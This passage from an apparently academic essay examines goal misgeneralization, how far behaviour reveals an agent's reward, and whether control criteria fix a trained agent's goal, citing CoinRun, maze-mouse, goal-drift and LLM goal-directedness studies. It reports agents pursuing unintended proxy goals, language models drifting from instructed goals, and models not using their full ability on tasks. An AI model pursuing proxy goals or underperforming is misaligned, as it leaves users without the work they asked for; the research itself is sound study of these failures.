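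Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain this by the way computers store colour. The network receives an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is present in both red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on green cannot see a red line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem and seems to prefer colour. When the line is green, the agent can see both objects, and if it goes to the line, it seems to prefer shape. Changing an object's colour works like the cardboard in Powers' cursor experiment, because it blocks one channel at a time and shows which one the agent needs.

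The explanation is good but incomplete. With black backgrounds, roughly half the agents preferred a red line to a green line and the rest preferred green. This preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in their choices between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so shape apparently mattered to it as well. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only one channel carries information, and expected no misgeneralization. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of these agents went for each, and the researchers could not explain why.

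They then trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one of the 512 was highly skilled and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who tested only 20 of these agents would probably have missed it. All these tests used stationary objects in a tiny maze, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that agents trained in richer environments might learn something more like a real preference for shape or colour.

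### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's choices in new situations form any pattern. They trained 298 agents to reach objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents were trained in one stage and others in two stages with different goals. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, running 100 trials for each of 276 pairs of objects. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

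The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, as chess federations score players, then tested the scores on pairs of objects they had held back. In about 90 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did, the opposite of the apparent result with the yellow gem.

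Agents trained on two goals in succession kept some attraction to features of the first, even when those features had no part in the later training. Brown and Young model this by treating an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises its features' values until the total reaches a fixed level, and more noticeable features gain faster. If the level is 5 and shape gains four times as fast as colour, an agent that trains on a red cross ends with a value of 4 for crosses and 1 for red. When it then trains on a red ring, red already supplies 1, so rings gain 3.2 of the remaining 4 and red gains 0.8. The agent now values crosses at 4 and rings at 3.2. Offered a blue cross and a blue ring, it would choose the cross more than two times in three, even though its most recent training rewarded it for reaching rings.

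The real model also allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the choices of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than the full set of goals an agent has trained on. Brown and Young used one kind of network and one seed for each training history. Given the results with 512 agents, this is a reason for caution about any single agent, but less so about patterns that recur across many histories. They also measured only which object the agent reached first, and did not move an object while the agent was approaching it.

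The amount of training also affects which goal an agent seems to have. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a mouse in a grid where the cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of runs and placed at random in the rest. The mouse first learned to drift up and left, then to head firmly for the top left corner, passing through the cheese when it could, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Stopping training in the middle would have produced a mouse that seemed to be aiming for the corner, even though the cheese had been placed at random in most runs.

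Their explanation is a trade-off between *regret*, the amount by which a policy's average reward falls short of the best possible, and the complexity of the policy. After *n* runs, an idealized learner favours policies for which

*n* × regret + *λ* log *n*

is small, where *λ* measures complexity and smaller terms are left out. Suppose that going to the corner has a regret of 0.1 and a *λ* of 5, while going to the cheese has no regret and a *λ* of 20. The corner wins until *n* is about 1,040, and after that the cheese wins. Elliott and colleagues proved their results for the idealized learner and then found the same pattern in a real network, with regret falling in steps as complexity rose.

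### Training against the proxy

If a few varied levels are enough to correct an agent, developers need to know how many. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy there at the expense of the true goal. They varied the share of these levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, in three small grid worlds. The cheese was usually in a corner in one world and on a dish in another, and the third world was a version of keys and chests.

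They first used the standard method, which draws training levels at random from a fixed mixture. In the corner and keys tasks, agents kept pursuing the proxy until about 10 per cent of levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1 per cent was enough. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and 1 level in 100 is distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner can lose at most 1 point in that level, so its average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training never finds exactly the best policy, and a run whose average reward ends within 0.01 of the best may have produced a mouse that always goes to the corner.

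The alternative is *minimax regret* training, which uses an adversary to find the levels where the agent's regret (the gap between its score and the best possible score) is highest, and trains the agent to keep that regret low. If a mouse only goes to the corner, the adversary would choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy whose maximum regret is close enough to the lowest possible will also be close to the best possible policy on any mixture of the available levels, so it cannot show goal misgeneralization on them.

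Adversaries used in practice are less thorough. One that was tested stores levels on which the agent has recently done badly and replays them. Another also makes small edits to such levels. In the corner experiment, every version worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, while the standard method failed at that share. The most flexible version, which was given the best possible score for each level, worked in all three worlds even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

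Outside a toy world, nobody knows the best possible score, so an adversary has to estimate it from the agent's best score so far. In the keys and chests environment, the agent rarely got high scores on distinguishing levels by chance. The adversary therefore underestimated how far the agent was from the best possible score and avoided the levels the agent most needed. The version that edited levels then did worse than ordinary random training.

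Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested trained mice in 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Mice trained with better methods, or on more levels that distinguished the cheese from the corner, reached the cheese in a larger part of the maze. Intermediate mice reached it in some places but not others. Neither "cheese" nor "corner" describes their goal well, and they may have reached the cheese in some cases only because it was on the way to the corner.

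Minimax regret needs a reward function that is still correct in the unusual levels, and an adversary that can find or make such levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where developers cannot meet the first condition. They train a system to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. They can mark its answers about those measurements, but not its answers about whether the sun was shining, because nobody recorded that. A system that gives its honest best guess about everything earns full marks in training, and so does one that gives whatever answer an evaluator would mark as correct. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce the honest system, even if every mark is right. This does not mean that training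 will usually produce the other one.

### Language models

Language models can misgeneralize from a few examples, without any reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large model from DeepMind, ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown letters before working out a sum. Gopher then asked the right number of questions when there were one or three unknowns, but often asked one question even when there were none. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. It could still do the arithmetic, and its goal seemed best described as asking at least one question before answering. The experiment varied only the number of unknowns, so it did not show whether Gopher would have asked about something else if the sum had contained no symbols to ask about.

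More recent studies examine *goal drift*, in which an agent moves away from a goal stated in its instructions. This failure is related to goal misgeneralization but doesn't fit Langosco and colleagues' definition, because the goal comes from a prompt rather than a reward function. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximize profit in a simulated stock market, then sent them news and messages that pressed them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest and weakest model, drifted noticeably. The others kept pursuing profit despite the pressure, as a control system would.

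Menon and colleagues also let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps, then gave its record to other models to continue. Several models that had resisted the messages now drifted too. Of those tested, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to pursuing profit. In another test, the researchers had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its instructions to cutting emissions without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. A second simulation, in which models ranked patients in an emergency room, suggested that the effect of an inherited record depends heavily on the setting.

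Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. Models often put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited. When Menon and colleagues stated that the whole budget included existing holdings, GPT-5-mini stopped drifting. Other models changed little, so unclear instructions cannot have been the main cause of their drift.

Investigators can also ask a language model what its goal is. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier study of goal drift in the same kind of stock market, had agents state their goal at the end of a run in which their instructions had told them to switch from one goal to another. Most of the agents that no longer stated the assigned goal described a mixture of it and the competing goal, such as a balanced portfolio of highly profitable stocks and stocks with negative emissions.

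## How far behaviour can reveal a reward

A language model's description of its own goal may be wrong, and most trained agents can't give one. An investigator studying a mouse in a simulated maze has only its moves as evidence. Computer scientists have worked out how much of a reward function anyone can recover from moves alone, and their results make the problem of Scheffler's crouching cat precise.

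Training produces a policy from a reward function, while *inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain an agent's policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the policy is *optimal*, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in a run, each multiplied by a discount factor *γ* once for each step before the agent receives it.

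They then described every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition as

(*P*π − *P*a)(*I* − *γP*π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0 for every action *a*.

Here *R* lists the reward for each state, *P*a gives the probabilities of moving between states under action *a*, and *P*π gives them under the agent's policy. The condition means the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then going back to its policy. A list of zeros satisfies it whatever the agent does. So does any constant reward in a task that never ends, because the agent then has no reason to prefer one action to another.

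Amin and Singh regard some of this ambiguity as harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change an agent's incentives, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can rule out a constant reward, which would give the agent no preferences, so they require a method to give the right answer only for agents that do prefer something. The ambiguity that matters is between reward functions that create different incentives but fit everything the agent has done so far.

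### Rewards along the way

Some reward functions look quite different and still make the same behaviour optimal. Engineers often add small rewards to guide an agent that is learning. This can go wrong, because a robot that earns a point for every step towards a door may keep stepping back and forth. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell found a kind of addition that avoids the problem. Give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and pay the agent for changes in potential:

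*R′* = *R* + *γ*Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where *s* is the state the agent leaves and *s′* is the state it enters. Over a whole run, what the agent gains on entering a state cancels what it pays on leaving it. If the potential is zero where the run ends, only −Φ of the starting state remains. Every policy loses that same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other additions are certain to be safe.

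For example, an agent starts at cell 3 of a five-cell corridor with a coin in cell 5. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and *γ* is 0.9. An agent that goes straight to the coin has a return of 0.9, and one that first steps back to cell 2 has a return of 0.9³, or 0.729. If each cell's potential is its number, except that cell 5 has a potential of zero because the episode ends there, the returns become −2.1 and −2.271. Both have fallen by 3, so going straight is still better by 0.171.

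Nobody watching an optimal agent could tell whether its reward function was *R* or *R′*, in this corridor or any other, as long as *γ* stayed the same. As with Runkel's Z and N, it seems reasonable to call *R* and *R′* two names for one goal. But they differ for an agent that considers only its next reward. At cell 3, such an agent has no reason under *R* to prefer either direction, while under *R′* it gets 0.6 for going right and −1.2 for going left. In any single task, other changes to the reward function also leave the optimal policies unchanged, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set.

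### Moving the coin

The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" make the same behaviour optimal when the coin is at cell 5. Moving the coin to cell 2 makes their optimal behaviours differ.

| Position of the coin | Best move and return if the goal is the coin | Best move and return if the goal is the wall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cell 5 | Right, 0.9 | Right, 0.9 |
| Cell 2 | Left, 1 | Right, 0.9 |

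If the agent still goes right, like the one in CoinRun, the coin is not its only goal, though it might still want the coin a little. Suppose the wall is worth *w* to the agent, the coin is worth *c*, and reaching either ends the episode. Going right shows only that 0.9*w* is at least *c*. An experimenter can narrow the range by keeping the coin one step away and moving the wall further off. If the agent chooses the wall at 7 steps but the coin when the wall is 8 steps away, the coin is worth between 0.48 and 0.53 times as much as the wall.

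Amin and Singh asked how many experiments an investigator would need to learn how much an agent values each state, if she could connect any state to any other. She first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose within each pair, halving the number of states each time until only the best is left. A similar procedure finds the worst. In each remaining state, she then offers the agent a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability *α* and the best with probability 1 − *α*. She adjusts *α* until the agent is almost indifferent, which shows how much it values that state. Each experiment can test many states at once, so 1,000 states would take about 10 experiments to find the best, 10 to find the worst, and 7 to find *α* for the others to within 0.01.

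Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated 10 by 10 mazes in which the experimenter could only add or remove walls. With a single maze, even the best standard method they tried misjudged at least one cell's reward by more than 5, when the largest reward was 10.

Variety also helps with agents that choose partly at random, if the investigator knows how randomness enters their choices. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two environments are typically enough to identify the reward if they differ suitably in their dynamics or discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which it is enough to observe two agents with the same reward function in different environments. It also proves that identification can fail when the environment includes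 exogenous variables, which the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather. These results concern rewards for states and actions. The same comparisons don't reveal potential-based bonuses, which depend on the step from one state to the next.

An investigator who knows an agent's reward function may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting, because she doesn't know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that has correctly learned in training that its usual treatment works for 60 per cent of patients and the alternative for 40 per cent. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit the training data equally well. In one, the usual treatment would work for 80 per cent of the new patients and the alternative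 for 20 per cent, while in the other the figures are 40 and 80 per cent. If the AI switches treatments, an observer might think its goal has changed when it is still trying to cure as many patients as possible. Bellot and colleagues also show when behaviour in training is enough to rule out at least one choice in the new setting, but in this example it rules out neither.

### Wanting the opposite and failing

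All of these methods assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or bad at it in a way the investigator already understands. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner may be perfect, lazy or perverse, and an observer sees only the resulting policy.

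Suppose the agent in the corridor always takes the coin by the shortest route, wherever the coin is. It may be a perfect maximizer of *R*, a reward function that gives 1 for the coin. Or its reward function may be −*R*, which gives −1 for the coin, and its planner may always choose the option with the lowest reward. Maximizing *R* is the same calculation as minimizing −*R*, so the two agents would behave identically in every possible corridor. Testing in new environments, which helped Amin and Singh, therefore can't distinguish them.

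The problem extends beyond opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because a planner that produces the same policy whatever the reward function is will always qualify.

This follows from allowing goal failure. If we insisted that agents always get what they want, we could rule out an agent that hates coins and always takes them, but we would also have to deny that the badly damped missile and the dog pawing at the closed door have the goals they fail to reach. If we allow failures of every kind, any goal is compatible with any behaviour. Ehring's bird could be trying to wound and doing it well, or trying to kill and doing it badly. A useful theory of goals has to allow some failures and exclude others, and behaviour alone doesn't show which ones to allow.

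The choice matters a great deal to someone who wants to help an agent get what it wants, though not to someone who already knows the agent's whole policy and only wants to predict what it will do. Armstrong and Mindermann considered machines that infer human preferences. If such a machine assumes nothing about how rational people are, then whatever it does, people might have a reward function for which its loss is at least half the largest possible. The choice also matters to anyone who plans to make an agent more skilful, because a better planner would bring a clumsy coin-seeker more coins but help an agent that hates coins avoid them.

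### Does simplicity help?

When too many hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Since a planner and reward function together produce the policy, no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But it takes very little extra code to turn a program for the policy into a pair that fits. One such pair combines a reward of zero with a planner that follows the policy whatever the reward is. Another gives a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. A third gives a reward of -1 for the same actions, with a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward. All three are about as simple as a pair can be, and we learn nothing useful from any of them about what a person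 wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person would probably be longer, because it would have to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to treat this as a bias and include its size. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions" about rewards or rationality, which nobody can deduce from observation alone.

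The weakest step in the argument is the conjecture that a sensible account is longer than necessary. Human behaviour is complicated, so the shortest program for it may be long too, and it might produce the behaviour from something like wants and a way of pursuing them. If so, the three artificial pairs would be slightly longer than the sensible one, because anyone constructing them would have to start from that program.

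The argument may also prove too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but we could describe the same events with empty initial conditions and a "law" that lists everything that happens. Few people would conclude from this that simplicity can't help us find the laws of physics.

These replies have some force against the artificial pairs, but they do little to rule out the perfect minimizer of −*R*. A program that finds the smallest number is about as long as one that finds the largest, and "−1" is barely longer than "1". To exclude the minimizer, we need a further assumption, such as that agents usually do better than chance by their own standards. Most people would accept that assumption, but it doesn't come from the behaviour itself. Control criteria similarly assume that a system's goal is whatever it defends against disturbances.

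### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It is based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. An investigator calculates MEG as follows.

1. Choose the decisions to explain and a *utility function*, which scores outcomes as a reward function does.
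2. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the agent except how well it does.
3. Choose whichever of these policies best predicts what the agent actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of guessing at random.

Suppose a mouse has cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese scores 1 and missing it scores −1. The policies in step 2 choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(*β* × utility), where *β* measures how strongly the utility affects the choice. The policy that best predicts the mouse's moves has *β* = ln 2, which gives moving towards the cheese a probability of 80 per cent. The average logarithm of the probability this policy assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Giving each direction equal probability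 yields ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score zero.

A mouse that moved *away* from the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because *β* can be negative. Similarly, if the agent always goes right in the corridor with the coin at cell 2, its first move gives a MEG of 0.69 each for the wall and the coin, since "avoid the coin" predicts the move just as well. For anyone who dislikes this result, MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative for agents that do worse than chance, which amounts to adopting the rule that excludes the perfect minimizer.

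MEG can also make an agent's goal look too narrow. In one experiment, an agent crossed a windy grid to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. As the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to four, MEG for the true reward function fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that an agent is trying. They also used an algorithm to find the utility function that best explained the agent's behaviour, and MEG for that function stayed high. The agent went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route very well. But the agent was optimal for the whole goal region. Blocking the nearest squares would have shown whether it would go to the others.

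MEG also cannot detect that an agent is pursuing something when that thing is absent from its environment. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so its MEG for cheese is zero whether it wanders at random or carefully searches every dead end. An investigator could test the mouse in mazes that do contain cheese, but MEG applies only to the range of situations in which she measures it, and can change if that range changes.

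### Tests of language models

A low score may also mean that an agent lacks skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate skill from effort by measuring what a model can do on parts of a task and then predicting how well it could do on the whole. Their measure is

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full ability − random),

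where each term is an average result. Suppose that stacking two blocks at random gives a tower 15 centimetres high, that a model using its full ability would build one of 18, and that it actually builds one of 17. Its goal-directedness is 2/3.

They tested eight models in March and April 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, but its measurements of the blocks were unreliable unless it repeated them. All the models measured each block more times when finding its height was the whole task than when it was part of a larger one. Gemini 1.5 Pro remarked that it should probably take more measurements, then went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level predicted from its abilities.

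The measure relies on the assumption that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that put equally little effort into every task would appear fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues also tested only the goal stated in the prompt. They note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early may be competently pursuing brevity instead of the stated goal.

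In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to reach a square in a grid, and looked for signs of a second goal. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door on the way, it always got the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards it. When the key was on one of two equally short routes, the model collected it in 67.3 per cent of runs.

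The key's attraction was weak, since only about 3 per cent of the model's moves were mistaken when there was no door. The model's reward function may have given keys a small value, or it may have rewarded only reaching the goal, while the model's planner sometimes treated the key as necessary. The percentages don't show which explanation is correct.

### Goals supplied in advance

Most of these methods can find only goals that someone has already thought of. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), for example, describes a network that uses an agent's path to infer its desires, beliefs and goal, choosing each from a set the researchers fixed beforehand. They could check its answers because they knew each simulated agent's desires and goal. Langosco and colleagues likewise had to list possible reward functions when they used the comparison of agents and devices from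 Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018).

| Method | What the investigator supplies | What she assumes about the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, as Amin and Singh use it | A list of states, but no list of goals | It acts optimally |
| The comparison of agents and devices by Orseau, McGill and Legg, as Langosco and colleagues use it | A list of possible reward functions and their probabilities | One of the listed goals or devices explains it |
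| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | A utility function, a class of them, or the variables the goal concerns | Its choices are otherwise as random as possible |
| The block tasks of Everitt and colleagues | One goal, stated in the prompt | It shows its full ability on small tasks |
| *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* | Fixed sets of goals and beliefs | It takes nearly the shortest route |

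Methods that don't need a list of goals still need a description of the world, and a poor description can hide the goal. Suppose an investigator records only which cell of the corridor the agent is in. An agent that always goes to the coin will then seem to want cell 5 on one day and cell 2 on the next, and no single reward function over cells will explain both. "Reach the coin" can be among the answers only if her description includes the coin's position.

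Rajcic and Søgaard think this difficulty has no end. A mouse that goes to some cheese might want that piece or any piece, and might want it now or later. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property we can measure, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Their examples don't support such a strong conclusion. Moving the cheese can show that a mouse is heading for the cheese and not for the corner, even if nobody has checked whether it would accept cream cheese.

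## Whether goal misgeneralization defeats control criteria

Moving a piece of cheese to see whether a mouse follows it is a simple control test. Much of the evidence for goal misgeneralization comes from tests like this, yet the same evidence suggests an argument against control criteria:

1. During training, several goals predict the same behaviour.
2. On a control criterion, a system has a goal because it compensates for disturbances to some outcome.
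3. In new situations, a trained agent compensates for disturbances to an outcome nobody expected, and agents that differ only in their random seed compensate for disturbances to different outcomes.
4. No control criterion specifies which disturbances count.
5. A control criterion therefore does not fix a trained agent's goal.

The claim about training is true of CoinRun, where the coin always lay against a wall at the far right during training. An agent trying to reach the coin, reach the wall or go right would have run the same way. Friedl and colleagues define an environment as ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. Suppose that in some other situation every policy that is optimal for the unintended goal is very bad for the intended one. Then an agent that pursues the unintended goal skilfully everywhere will do perfectly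 in training and badly in that situation.

Training excludes many goals. An agent that wanted to touch monsters or stay at the start would have scored nothing. But goals don't have to be perfectly indistinguishable in training to cause trouble. In the world of apples, shields and monsters, Shah and colleagues point out that training contained enough information to tell the goals apart, because the agent earned points for apples and never for shields. Even so, an agent that always preferred shields would have done well in short runs, when a monster was nearly always around.

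### Observed behaviour and dispositions

The definition of a control criterion leaves open whether the system must already have compensated for disturbances. Under an *observed-behaviour criterion*, a system's goal is the outcome it has protected so far. Under a *dispositional criterion*, its goal is the outcome it would protect against a suitable range of disturbances, even if they never occur.

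Goal misgeneralization is a serious problem for the observed-behaviour criterion when the observations come only from training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. In later tests, given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, some chose the line and others chose the gem. Someone judging the agents only by their training runs would have had to conclude that all 100 had the same goal, or that none had a definite one.

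The same result does not count against a dispositional criterion. Two thermostats from one factory may hold rooms at 19 and 21 degrees because someone set their dials differently, but that doesn't make control a bad guide to what a thermostat maintains. Similarly, the 100 agents ended up with different networks, so on a dispositional criterion they can have different goals. Their differences show that a reward function and a training procedure do not determine an agent's goal. That is a problem for developers, but it is not the argument's conclusion.

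### Which disturbances count

A defender of the dispositional criterion can't require an agent to withstand every disturbance, since no agent reaches the coin if someone cuts the power. Tugby's definition of persistence covers only disturbances "within a certain range", but a critic will ask who chooses the range. If it includes only levels with the coin at the end, the CoinRun agent persists in approaching the coin as reliably as it persists in anything, but this is no longer true if the range also includes levels with the coin in the middle.

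Nagel thought that a system was more directively organized if it could compensate for a wider range of changes, which suggests comparing the ranges for the two candidate goals, reaching the coin and moving right. As long as the coin is at the end of the level, the CoinRun agent gets closer to it despite pits and monsters, but it moves right despite the same obstacles wherever the coin is. The range for moving right therefore includes the whole range for reaching the coin and more, so we can compare them without deciding how much each disturbance matters.

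This doesn't always work. Some of the mice that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested reached the cheese in certain places but not in others. Suppose that one of these mice goes to the cheese when it is nearby and otherwise goes to the corner. Neither goal's range of cheese positions contains the other's, so an investigator would have to decide how much each position counts. She could say that the mouse's goal is "the cheese if it is near, and otherwise the corner", which the mouse achieves wherever the cheese is. But anyone can invent a goal like this to fit any behaviour, much as Armstrong and Mindermann could construct a reward function from any policy. To exclude such goals, she would have to limit how complicated a goal can be, and she can't get that limit from facts about control. The missing list of disturbances therefore makes it hard to say what these mice's goals are, but it hardly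 matters for the CoinRun agent.

### How anyone knows the goal is wrong

Defenders of control criteria have a stronger reply, which is that the critic needs such a criterion to show that the CoinRun agent has the wrong goal. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it and went on jumping over pits on its way to the end. This is a control finding because the agent generally did nothing to restore its disturbed distance from the coin, although it did overcome obstacles to moving right. Without some rule for inferring goals from findings like this, the researchers would have learned only that the agent's score fell, and they would have had no grounds for calling it *goal* misgeneralization. The critic's case that control criteria cannot settle what agents are aiming at therefore relies on a control criterion to show that trained agents protect unexpected outcomes.

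The critic may answer that she adopted the criterion only to show what follows from it. That is a fair way to argue, but she then has to derive a bad consequence, such as two incompatible goals for one agent. In CoinRun, applying the criterion replaced a worse answer about the agent's goal with a better one.

She might also say that control tests can rule out goals but cannot establish one. This is a better answer, and it fits Runkel's remark that Powers' test gives stronger evidence against control than for it. Moving the coin made the coin an unlikely goal but left several others possible. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals, such as heading for a tall wall that faces left, might also explain their agents' behaviour, and say that finding one plausible unintended goal is enough for their purposes. But most scientific hypotheses have the same limitation, and we don't usually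 conclude from it that there is nothing to find out.

### Powers' test on the CoinRun agent

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained another agent on *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A script that chose at random between running right and two other rightward moves got it in 55.50 per cent, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was pursuing the coin. They think the small difference may be due to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. In one level the agent kept jumping against the wall at the right-hand end, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

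The table applies Powers' test to three variables the CoinRun agent might be controlling, and gives the behaviour to expect in each case.

| Disturbance | If it controls its distance to the coin | If it controls its distance to the end wall | If it controls its rightward progress | Run, or only a prediction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move the coin to the middle | Goes to the coin | Runs past the coin to the wall | Runs past the coin and on to the right | Run by Langosco and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues: it usually ran on |
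| Remove the coin | Searches, or loses direction | Runs to the wall | Runs right | Run in part: Langosco and colleagues compared images with and without a coin, and the network that estimates future reward gave them much the same values |
| Make the end wall permeable | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall or comes back to it | Goes through and keeps running | Run by Langosco and colleagues: it went through all 114 times |
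| Move the end wall to the far left, behind the agent | Goes to the coin | Runs left | Runs right | Only a prediction |
| Push the agent back during a run | Returns towards the coin | Returns towards the wall | Runs right again | Only a prediction |

Suppose someone moves the coin 30 squares to the left of the wall. If nothing controls the distance between the agent and the coin, the agent should finish about 30 squares further from the coin than usual. An agent that runs on to the wall does this, so distance to the coin fails the test completely. Rightward progress does best in the tests so far, though moving the wall behind the agent would be a useful further check.

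Pushing the agent back would not help to choose between the three variables, because the agent should make up the lost ground on all of them. The push could show whether there is any control at all, since a script that played back a recorded list of moves would finish short of its usual place. Langosco and colleagues' agent has no memory and chooses each action from the current screen. If someone pushed it back to a place it had just passed, it would see much the same screen and presumably run on as before. The prediction is therefore fairly safe, but this kind of compensation also seems easy to achieve. The script that Armstrong and colleagues used for comparison senses nothing, and it would also run to the right again.

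The trained agent differs from that script in its response to pits and monsters. A harder test would be a level where the agent has to go left first in order to advance. An agent that controls its progress over the whole level should take the detour, while one that has only learned to press right and jump when something is in the way should get stuck. The agent that kept jumping at the wall could be either kind.

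Powers' test also requires checking that the system senses the variable. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent request its next move from an expert whenever it was unsure what to do. It requested help most often at the far right wall, and rarely when it encountered a coin in the middle of a level. They then trained two programs to decide when the agent should request help. One, given the screen, requested help 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The other, given only the agent's internal summary of the screen, requested help 6.1 per cent of the time with a coin and 13.4 per cent without one, and seemed to be responding to ledges. If the coin is missing from the agent's summary, the agent can't be controlling its distance from the coin.

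Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may become unsure at the wall because it realizes there is no coin. This is hard to reconcile with their evidence that the agent doesn't register coins. A simpler explanation is that successful training runs always ended at that spot, so the agent never learned what to do next.

### A patchwork of responses

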